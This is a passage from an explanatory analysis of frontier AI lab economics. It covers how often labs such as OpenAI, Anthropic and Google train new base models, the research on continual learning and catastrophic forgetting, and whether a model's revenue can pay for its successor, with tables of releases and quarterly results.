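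- all three from scratch: 4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 8.1
- only the largest from scratch: 4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40 ≈ 4.5

Shrinking the largest model to make the smaller ones cuts the cost of training the family by a factor of 1.8, and nearly all the remaining cost is the largest model. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) notes that the original method also needs the large model's training data. A lab has this data for its own models, but an outsider working with someone else's model may not.

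Pruning is still in use. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish-language model made this way and reports that the technique needs less than 3% of the original pretraining data. But pruning can't produce the larger model that a leader wants next.

It is mostly unknown whether the largest models of 2025 and 2026 reuse weights in any of these ways, because labs keep such details secret. Outsiders can detect a simpler practice, in which a lab gives a base model new mid-training or post-training without changing its size or design.

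### Which OpenAI releases shared a base model

Outsiders infer how OpenAI's models are related mainly from their knowledge cutoffs and prices. A base model's knowledge stops at about the date when the lab collected its data, so models with different cutoffs probably have different bases. Larger models cost more to run, so similar prices suggest similar sizes. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written by the AI Futures Project before GPT-5 came out, used both clues and counted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as separate base models.

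OpenAI made its o-series by adding reinforcement learning to base models, so that they reason at length before they answer. The AI Futures Project guessed that both o1 and the o3 announced in December 2024 came from GPT-4o. The o3 released in April 2025 had quite different benchmark scores, and the group thought it came from GPT-4.1.

Later evidence suggests that GPT-4.1 was less new than the group supposed. Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI said in a 2025 interview that the standard-sized GPT-4.1 reused an older pretrained model, with changes to mid-training and post-training. She didn't name the older model, but the *Subliminal Learning* paper of the same year points to GPT-4o. In its experiments, a model trained on strings of numbers from another model that preferred a certain animal could pick up that preference, but generally only if the two had started from the same weights. The effect appeared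 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

If this is right, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.1 and probably both versions of o3 all come from one pretraining run done before May 2024. The cutoff date would also be a weaker clue, since further training on recent data can move it. The AI Futures Project had allowed for this possibility but would have called the result a new base, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new base.

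GPT-5's base model is less certain. The AI Futures Project expected OpenAI to build GPT-5 on GPT-4.5 or a new model of similar size, with about $2 billion of compute. Epoch AI concluded after the release that OpenAI had used a smaller model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* implies that no model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a fully new base, but gives no source. Some outside observers infer from prices and hardware that GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 were larger than GPT-5, which would mean that OpenAI changed the base at least once after GPT-5.

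GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a lab training a new base model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it in April 2026 as "a new base, as a new pre-train", in a statement reproduced on LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT 6*. OpenAI also raised the price from $2.50 to $5 per million input tokens.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September and probably also has a new base. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from OpenAI's largest training run to date, and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets" on pretraining. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals when asked whether it was a new pre-train.

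Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the model "lightly looped", meaning it reuses layers as Nanbeige does. That would suggest a new base model, but Raschka treats claims about Astra's architecture as rumours. The name GPT-6 is weak evidence of one, because OpenAI had reportedly considered calling the model GPT-5.7.

| Release | Date | Likely base model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | New | Outside inference |
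| o1 | December 2024 | GPT-4o's | Outside inference |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | New and larger | Price and press reports |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | An older one, probably GPT-4o's | Pokrass and an experiment |
| o3 | April 2025 | GPT-4.1's | Outside inference |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Disputed, but smaller than GPT-4.5 | Outside inference |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No full retraining reported, possible change of size | Press report and prices |
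| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | New | Brockman |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Probably new | Size of the run |

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each version of GPT used more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely used less than GPT-4.5's, and attributes this to the relative returns on pretraining and post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, even though it added far less compute.

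Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model that performs equally well costs $20 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to post-train, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The estimate is rough because the data are limited and the savings vary by benchmark.

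OpenAI could in theory have obtained an even better model by applying the same post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and compute. Each attempt at a task during reinforcement learning takes longer and costs more on a larger model, as do the experiments needed to find good settings. Suitable training tasks were also scarce. Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had reason not to wait.

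GPT-5 shows that a lab can release a better flagship without a bigger pretraining run, though it wasn't necessarily cheaper to develop. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on R&D compute to almost double in 2025, to about $9 billion, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Epoch AI didn't expect this to last. Labs could raise post-training compute quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, while it was a small part of the total. After about another year at that rate, any further increase would require a much larger training budget. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Astra's record-sized run confirmed this prediction a year later.

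### Anthropic, Google and the Chinese labs

Anthropic reveals little about its base models, so outsiders rely on prices. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, Dubois infers from prices that Anthropic's models are significantly larger than others. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. This was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7, suggesting a new and larger base model. Some observers think the Opus 4 models are revisions of a single pretrained model, but this is a guess that Anthropic has not confirmed. Price is an imperfect measure of size. For example, the AI Futures Project suspected that OpenAI had marked up GPT-4.5 to discourage heavy use.

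Google has been more open about this. It said that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was not derived from an earlier model, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, was based on Gemini 3 Pro. As at OpenAI, a new base was followed by at least one release that built on it.

Chinese labs publish more because many of them release their weights. DeepSeek built R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, on the base model of its earlier V3. The AI Futures Project puts post-training at around 20% of R1's training compute. Moonshot went further with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 by continuing to pretrain the base model of Kimi K2. That model had trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens, and Moonshot added roughly 15 trillion more, from both images and text. This costly run produced a new base model, but Moonshot didn't train it from scratch. Since the original run was about as large as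 the new one, reusing its weights could save a lot of compute.

### How often labs start from scratch, and what they keep

OpenAI made thirteen main releases from GPT-4o to Astra, counting o1, o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but leaving out previews and smaller versions. Four of them probably had new base models, and one or two more may have. The four came about nine, fourteen and four months apart. Most releases therefore involved no pretraining from scratch. Even a new base might have begun from older weights, as Kimi K2.5's did, so the number pretrained from scratch could be lower than four.

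This pattern fits how long changes take to test. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, Dubois says a change to post-training can take days to test, while a change to an earlier stage can take months. Developers usually try an improvement at the end of the process first and build it into the earlier stages later. In open-source work too, Dubois sees far more post-trained models than new bases. Labs have also spent months tuning the later stages around an established base, so a new base may be better in itself but still need a lot of work before it makes a better product.

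Labs eventually replace the base model because a larger one offers gains that are hard to get otherwise. According to Dubois, larger models usually need fewer reasoning tokens to reach an answer, and GPT-5.5 runs about twice as fast as its predecessor on most tasks. A larger base model is also a stronger starting point for later post-training.

When a lab does start from scratch, it discards only the weights and keeps the rest of its work, including its graded tasks for reinforcement learning, much as the Dota team did for Rerun. The old model can also help make the new one, for instance by writing code or checking the training. According to Axios, Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant part in supervising its training.

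The first premise of the reset argument is therefore true of new base models but not of most new releases. A leader can spread the cost of one pretraining run over several products and a year or more of sales. By the time it replaces the base, reusing the old weights could usually save only a small part of the next run. The leader therefore loses little by starting from scratch, unless post-training could have kept the old base competitive for longer.

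## How far a trained model can be improved without a new run

A leading lab could avoid part of the cost of a new generation of models if its existing model kept getting better. In continual learning, a model makes lasting improvements from new data or experience after release, without a new pretraining run. Such a model would keep what it learned on one task and use it on later ones, as an employee does.

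Released models mostly don't keep learning from use. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes how a user usually corrects the system, someone patches its instructions, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back. Labs and their customers compensate in several ways, most of which leave the released model unchanged.

| Method | What changes | What lasts |
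|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model reads before answering | Nothing, once the session ends |
| Stored notes | A file that the model writes and rereads | The notes |
| Retrieval | A collection of documents that the system searches | The documents |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, using examples for one purpose | A specialised version |
| Periodic post-training | The weights, in rounds that the lab plans | A new release for all users |
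| Continual pretraining | The weights, in a large run on broad data | A new base model |
| Continual learning | The model in service, again and again | Skills and knowledge that build up |

The first three methods depend on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up facts or patterns from the text it is given. This can work very well, but the model has to reread the material in each new session. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests such methods on models including Claude Sonnet 5. Its agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) learn from feedback on their work without any change to their weights.

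Periodic post-training comes closest to continual learning, and differs from it partly in how often the model is trained. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent's experience from real use and repeatedly trains on it with reinforcement learning. A lab that did this every day would have something close to a continually learning model, but two technical problems make this difficult.

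### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills during training on new ones. A network uses the same weights for many skills, and training changes those weights to reduce errors on the current data. If that data contains only German text, training does nothing to preserve the model's English.

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) by training networks on long sequences of equally difficult tasks. They paired up 1,000 classes of pictures, so a network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training pictures and 200 test pictures. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear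 model, or worse.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network started with five classes of pictures and received five more at a time until it had 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting couldn't explain a poor result. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

The failure was more dramatic in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant trained with the PPO algorithm learned to walk over about three million training steps, but then its performance collapsed, although its surroundings hadn't changed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Developers have also used PPO to train language models on human feedback.

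Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near copies of one another. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least-used units to random values during training. In the 100-class experiment, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity. Ash and Adams' shrink-and-perturb method also helped. Researchers still don't fully understand why such random changes work, according to *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, which divides plasticity loss into two types with different mechanisms.

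Dohare and colleagues didn't test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. They also found that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, and that it was worst in their smaller networks. Plasticity loss is therefore probably a minor problem for a lab that updates a large model a few times a year. A model that learned from its users every day for years would be at much greater risk.

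### Continuing the pretraining

The best evidence that a lab can cheaply update a whole language model comes from *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took models already trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text and trained them further on either 300 billion tokens from a newer English collection or 200 billion tokens of German. They used models with 405 million and 9.6 billion weights, but trained only the smaller size on German.

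Their method has three parts:

1. Raise the learning rate again, since the old model finished training at a low one.
2. Lower it gradually over the new run.
3. Replay some of the old data by mixing it into the new, to limit forgetting.

Replay made up 5% of the tokens in the English update and 25% in the German one. It took the place of some new data, so it required no extra compute. For comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues trained other models from scratch on the old and new data together. The table gives results for the larger model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

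| Training | Tokens needed for the update | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | None | 1.75 | 2.24 | 43.45 |
| Continued, no replay | 300 billion | 1.98 | 2.00 | 47.53 |
| Continued, 5% replay | 300 billion | 1.79 | 2.00 | 47.68 |
| From scratch on both | 600 billion | 1.72 | 2.02 | 48.00 |

The updated model nearly matched the retrained one with half the compute. In the German experiment, updating took 60% less compute than retraining. Without replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new training, the small model's loss on the old English data rose from 2.17 to 3.56. With replay, it rose only to 2.33, and the model's average loss over both languages was the same as the retrained model's.

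The updated model did worse than the retrained one on one benchmark, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four choices per question. It scored 28.79%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the retrained model scored 37.78%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their models had trained on too little data for this test, and they mention another team that used similar techniques and improved its MMLU score. They also ran each experiment only once, so chance may have contributed to the gap.

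Whenever a lab reuses old weights, it saves only the training it has already done, so the saving is a smaller share of the total when the new run is larger. If the new data had been nine times as large as the old, continuing the old model would have saved only a tenth of the training needed to start over on all the data.

The study doesn't show that an old model can gain abilities that a new run would not give it. It compared updated models with models retrained on all the data, and the model's size, design and tokenizer stayed the same. Most of the experiments involved a single update. A base model updated five times might drift further from a freshly trained one.

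Continued pretraining can add a capability, though at considerable expense. In a larger case, Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained its V2 model on 6 trillion more tokens, 30% of them replayed from earlier training data, and greatly improved its coding while keeping most of its general language ability. DeepSeek started from a version saved before the learning rate had come down. Starting there avoids the damage from raising the rate again, which Ibrahim and colleagues found even when the data stayed the same. A lab that expects to continue training a model can keep such a version.

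It isn't clear whether very large models forget more or less than smaller ones. Without replay, Ibrahim and colleagues' larger model forgot slightly less than their smaller one, with loss on the old data rising by 0.23 compared with 0.27. But *CLaaS* cites research in which larger language models forgot more. Both findings come from models far smaller than those at the frontier.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

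Labs now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, which seems to damage old skills less than other post-training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers that developers supply. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks.

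Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved models on a new task while preserving nearly all of their old performance. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but the models then forgot a substantial amount of what they had learned before. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on other tasks. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings, so the result doesn't depend on one badly chosen learning rate.

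Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible answer:

KL = sum over all answers of *p*(old) × ln[*p*(old) ÷ *p*(new)]

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the old model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. If developers train it only on examples of B, it might end up giving A 1% of the time, B 97% and a wrong answer 2%, a KL divergence of about 2.6. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own answers and gets a reward for either A or B. If both become more likely in proportion, it ends up giving A 73.5% of the time, B 24.5% and a wrong answer 2%, a divergence of only 0.3. Both new models are right 98% of the time, but the one trained only on B has changed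 far more.

Across methods and settings, this divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the answers a model is trained on matter more than the training method.

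Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that idea by comparing methods with and without negative examples. Forgetting depended on whether the model trained on its own answers, and negative examples did not explain the difference.

This helps explain how labs can add skills to one base model for a year or so without ruining it. It may also imply a limit, because a model that learns from its own attempts can only reinforce answers it already gives some of the time, so it learns little from tasks far beyond the base model's ability.

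### Models that change themselves

In the work described so far, developers choose the data and decide when to train. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues gave part of that job to the model in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). In SEAL, their system, a model reads a passage and writes its own study notes, such as facts that follow from the text. A program then fine-tunes the model on the passage and the notes, and tests it on questions without showing it the passage. The model earns a reward for notes that lead to better answers, so it gradually learns to write more useful ones.

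The table gives the share of questions that a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly after different kinds of training.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before it learned to write them well | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
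| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which shows how poorly ordinary fine-tuning stores new facts. SEAL's notes helped a great deal, slightly more than those of the much larger GPT-4.1. But when the model learned one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. The method is also slow, because the program has to fine-tune and test a model to evaluate each set of notes, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

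The original model could understand the passages when they were in its context. For a customer who wants correct answers about a document, supplying the document is therefore simpler and more reliable than using SEAL. Changing the weights becomes more attractive when the material is too long for the context, or when the model needs a skill that is hard to write down.

Adding even a handful of facts to a trained model remains difficult. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models from the Qwen3 family twenty facts in sequence and tested how well they could use the earlier ones. The models could easily recite a new fact, but varied examples taught them to use it on unfamiliar questions better than repetition did. Some facts that had disappeared from a model's answers were still detectable in its probabilities, so forgetting doesn't always erase the information.

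In a transformer, the design behind most language models, one part responds to each new token in the context, but the layers that hold long-term knowledge stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, proposes a different design called Hope, which has several sets of layers that update at different rates. Layers that update often adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while the slower ones keep information for longer.

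In one test, models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English from material in their context. An ordinary model did reasonably well when it learned one language at a time, but much worse when it learned them in sequence. Hope with three extra levels of memory learned them in sequence and almost matched the ordinary model's one-at-a-time results. For some other tests, Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights by training them on another 15 billion tokens. A lab might therefore be able to add such memory to a model it already has.

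Hope also did well as an ordinary language model. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, it averaged 58.0 on a set of standard measures, compared with 53.4 for a transformer. The transformer was better at finding details in a text, scoring 67.3 to Hope's 41.9 on one test of this. Hope's largest run from scratch took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is more than 600,000 times as large. The tests also measured memory over long texts, which is easier to study than improvement over months of work.

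### Testing, serving and privacy

A method for updating a model in use would be awkward to sell even if it worked perfectly. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of such updates is the "loss of certification", which matters more than computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' own tests, gathered before and after release, all apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change every day, nobody can be sure that last month's results still hold. A harmful change could come from a careless update or from users who deliberately teach the model something bad.

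The same work proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file, although one step in its argument is unresolved. Keeping the file identical would make it easier to return to the tested version, but the lab would still need to test what the model had learned since. Periodic releases let a lab test once for all users, which is a good reason to prefer them even if faster updates are possible.

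Serving the model also becomes harder if each customer's version learns separately. A provider keeps inference cheap partly by running many customers' requests through one copy of the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so a thousand full versions would need a petabyte.

Low-rank adapters, which Zweiger and colleagues used for SEAL, make this more manageable. They leave the original weights unchanged and add a correction made from two much thinner grids. For a grid of 8,000 by 8,000, an adapter of rank 16 needs 256,000 weights instead of 64 million, or 0.4%. A provider could store one adapter per customer, but such a small correction may limit how much the model can learn.

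Separate versions for each customer would at least protect privacy. If one shared model learned from everybody, a law firm's confidential documents might influence the answers its competitors received. Deleting a document from a searchable collection is also much easier than removing its effects from a model's weights. But a lab that keeps what it learns from each customer separate can't combine it into a better model for everyone, which is how continual learning would affect competition most.

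### Whether labs need continual learning

Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI's inability to learn on the job is a central limit on what it can do. His example is a video editor, who spends months learning what the audience likes and which trade-offs the employer prefers. Language models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but Patel has no way to help them improve as a human editor would, so he still hires people for tasks that involve only reading and writing text.

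Amodei doubts that models need to learn in this way. Broad training already gives them more knowledge than any one person has, and in-context learning can supply much of the rest. He points out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He says coding customers rarely complain that a model hasn't spent a year at the company, because it can read the code and understand the project at once. He expects these two kinds of learning to be enough for trillions of dollars in revenue, though he accepts there may be gaps.

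Patel replies that coding is a special case, since the code itself is a written record of the project. Few other jobs leave one as complete. The real disagreement seems to be over how much of workers' experience can be written down. If most of it can be, notes and a long context can replace continual learning, but a model would have to practise to acquire judgement that people can't put into words.

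They also disagree about how long contexts can get. Patel says context lengths had stayed in roughly the same range for about two years, and that models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei considers this an engineering problem that labs can solve by training on longer contexts and finding enough memory to serve them. At 250 words a minute, a person would read a million tokens in only about 50 hours, and about 20 million in six months of full-time reading (about 1,000 hours).

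Anthropic's revenue has grown since then, even though no leading lab appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights keep learning from use. That supports Amodei, but it doesn't answer Patel's point about jobs like the editor's, where the sales that labs miss out on are hard to see. Amodei also said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had "a good chance" of solving it within a year or two, so by early 2028 at the latest.

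As of December 2026, the second premise of the reset argument therefore holds for the largest improvements but not for the smaller ones between them. A lab can update an old base model's knowledge for perhaps half the cost of retraining it, and can add skills through reinforcement learning with little forgetting. No experiment described here brought an old model up to the standard of a larger and better-designed successor. Both the leader and its competitors can use these methods to delay their next pretraining runs.

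## Whether the leader can and will pay for the next generation

Post-training can delay the need for a new base model, but a lab that wants to stay at the frontier eventually has to pay for one. By then, its current model may not have earned enough to fund it. Even a leader with plenty of money might hesitate, because some of the next model's revenue will only replace revenue from the old one.

### Profitable models, unprofitable labs

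In August 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained how a lab can lose money although every one of its models is profitable. He was talking to John Collison, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, a podcast interview. In his example, which *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes, a model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. But in 2024 the lab also trains a successor for $1 billion. If each model keeps earning twice its cost, and each successor keeps costing ten times as much, the accounts look like this:

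| Year | Revenue from the last model | Cost of training the next | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The losses come entirely from scaling up. If the lab spent only $1 billion on training again in 2025, it would make a $1 billion profit.

This version leaves out the cost of running the model, which Amodei included when he talked to Patel in February 2026. In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train earns $4 billion in a year and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes $2 billion after both costs, but the lab also spends $10 billion on the next model that year, so the lab loses $7 billion for the year.

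Patel objected that a lab can't treat the next model as an optional investment. If it stopped training, it might make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei replied that the scale-up has to end eventually, because compute was growing about threefold a year and the economy can't grow nearly that fast. Once each new model costs about as much as the last, the profit on each becomes a profit for the company. Patel still thought that a lab could charge high prices only while its model was better than the alternatives, so it would have to keep improving forever.

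### When a model can pay for its successor

A lab pays its own way only if its current model earns enough before a rival overtakes it:

monthly revenue × margin × months on sale ≥ cost of the next generation

The margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of running the model. The cost on the right-hand side should cover the whole research programme, not just the final training run. If Amodei's figures include only the final run, adding the rest of the research cost would make his models look much less profitable.

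The next table starts from his second example, a $1 billion model with sales of $4 billion a year, and changes the other inputs. Compute spending has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, as You found, so those rates seem more realistic than tenfold. The four months on sale and the 30% margin are estimates for GPT-5.

| Months on sale | Margin | Growth in cost | Earned before being overtaken | Cost of the next generation | Surplus or shortfall |
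|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75% | 10× | $3.0 billion | $10 billion | −$7.0 billion |
| 12 | 75% | 4× | $3.0 billion | $4 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 12 | 75% | 3× | $3.0 billion | $3 billion | 0 |
| 18 | 75% | 3× | $4.5 billion | $3 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| 4 | 75% | 3× | $1.0 billion | $3 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 12 | 30% | 3× | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| 12 | 75% | 1× | $3.0 billion | $1 billion | +$2.0 billion |

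The model earns back its own $1 billion cost in every row, but it earns enough to pay for its successor in only three. Followers can hurt the leader by catching up sooner, which shortens the time it has the best model on sale, and by cutting prices, which reduces its margin.

The table's least realistic assumption is that revenue stays at $4 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, much faster than its compute bill. A lab growing like that can finance a much more expensive successor than its sales at launch alone would support.

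### What GPT-5 earned

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) is the most detailed public test of Amodei's claim. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for individual models, so the study counted all the company's revenue from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. It estimated revenue of about $6 billion and inference costs of about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30% (90% confidence interval: 25% to 45%).

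Other running costs used up the rest. Staff who ran the models rather than doing research cost about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and offices and administration $0.2 billion. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before paying for research and Microsoft's share of its revenue, reportedly about 20%.

To estimate the cost of developing GPT-5, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on it began only after the release of o3 in April 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development between then and August. Recovering that would have taken ten months at a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month, but GPT-5 had only four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three months.

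GPT-5 didn't recover its own development cost, so it failed an easier test than the self-financing condition. OpenAI's research spending was still rising while GPT-5 was on sale, so GPT-5's gross profit could have paid for less than half of the work on its successors.

The four-month window may be too short, because GPT-5.2 possibly used the same base model as GPT-5, so Sevilla and colleagues also tried a window that runs to the end of February 2026. Gross profit over that period was about $4 billion, but development, including the work on GPT-5.2, cost over $7 billion. They stress that any division of costs between models is partly arbitrary, because research for one model also helps later ones.

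OpenAI's margin was low partly because it chose to serve free users, who took 40–50% of its inference compute. Without them, the margin would have been 60–67%, not far below the 75% in Amodei's example. A lab that serves hundreds of millions of people for free is spending money to gain future customers and advertising revenue, which leaves less for its next model.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

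Quarterly accounts give a more direct test of the self-financing condition. An operating result roughly matches that condition because it subtracts the cost of developing the next model from what the current ones earn in the same months. Both labs also publish or give investors an adjusted result that excludes share-based pay, and Anthropic's also excludes certain charitable contributions.

| Lab and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted result | Adjusted margin |
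|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −$0.6 billion | −13% |
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | +$2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | +$2.5 billion | 15% |
| OpenAI, second | $6.7 billion | Not reported | −$10.1 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third | $10.0 billion | About −$13.5 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |

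Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's first-quarter revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) cites a half-year operating loss of $693 million from the company's stock-market filing, and the first-quarter operating loss is derived from that figure. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

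Anthropic met the condition in the second quarter, with an operating profit of $974 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it then returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed its expensive short-term computing capacity. The loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't show that it could no longer cover its own costs.

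But operating expenses grew faster than revenue from the second quarter to the third, rising 65% while revenue rose 47%. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was cutting prices aggressively at the time, so competition was probably part of the reason.

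OpenAI was far from financing itself: it spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue, though the ratio had improved since the second quarter. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that its adjusted loss grew even as revenue rose by almost half. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which also cautions that an operating loss differs from the cash a company uses.

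The revenue figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This affects revenue and margins more than profit or loss in dollars, because a lab that counts such sales in full also records the partner's share as an expense. The accounting difference can't explain a gap of more than $13 billion between the adjusted results.

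### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

A single quarter's results can be misleading, because labs order data centres a year or two before they know how many customers they will have. In his conversation with Patel, Amodei described profit as largely a result of underestimating demand, and loss as a result of overestimating it. His example is a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for training and half to serve customers. Serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion.

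If the same lab could sell only $100 billion, serving customers would take about $33 billion of compute, leaving $67 billion for training, and the lab would just break even. If it could sell $200 billion, serving customers would take $67 billion, and the lab would make a $100 billion profit but have only $33 billion left for training. Higher sales can therefore slow work on the next model, at least until new data centres open. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a lab can avoid this by buying extra capacity at short notice, at a higher price.

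A lab that seriously overestimates its revenue could go bankrupt. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute for a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold in a year instead of tenfold would be enough to cause this.

Amodei also thinks extra training compute brings diminishing returns. In his example, raising its share of the budget from 50% to 70% would cost $20 billion and allow a model only 1.4 times as large. The money might be better spent serving customers or hiring better engineers. Patel pointed out that the extra spending looks more valuable if a competitor is doing it. Amodei agreed there would be some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

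### What outside capital changes

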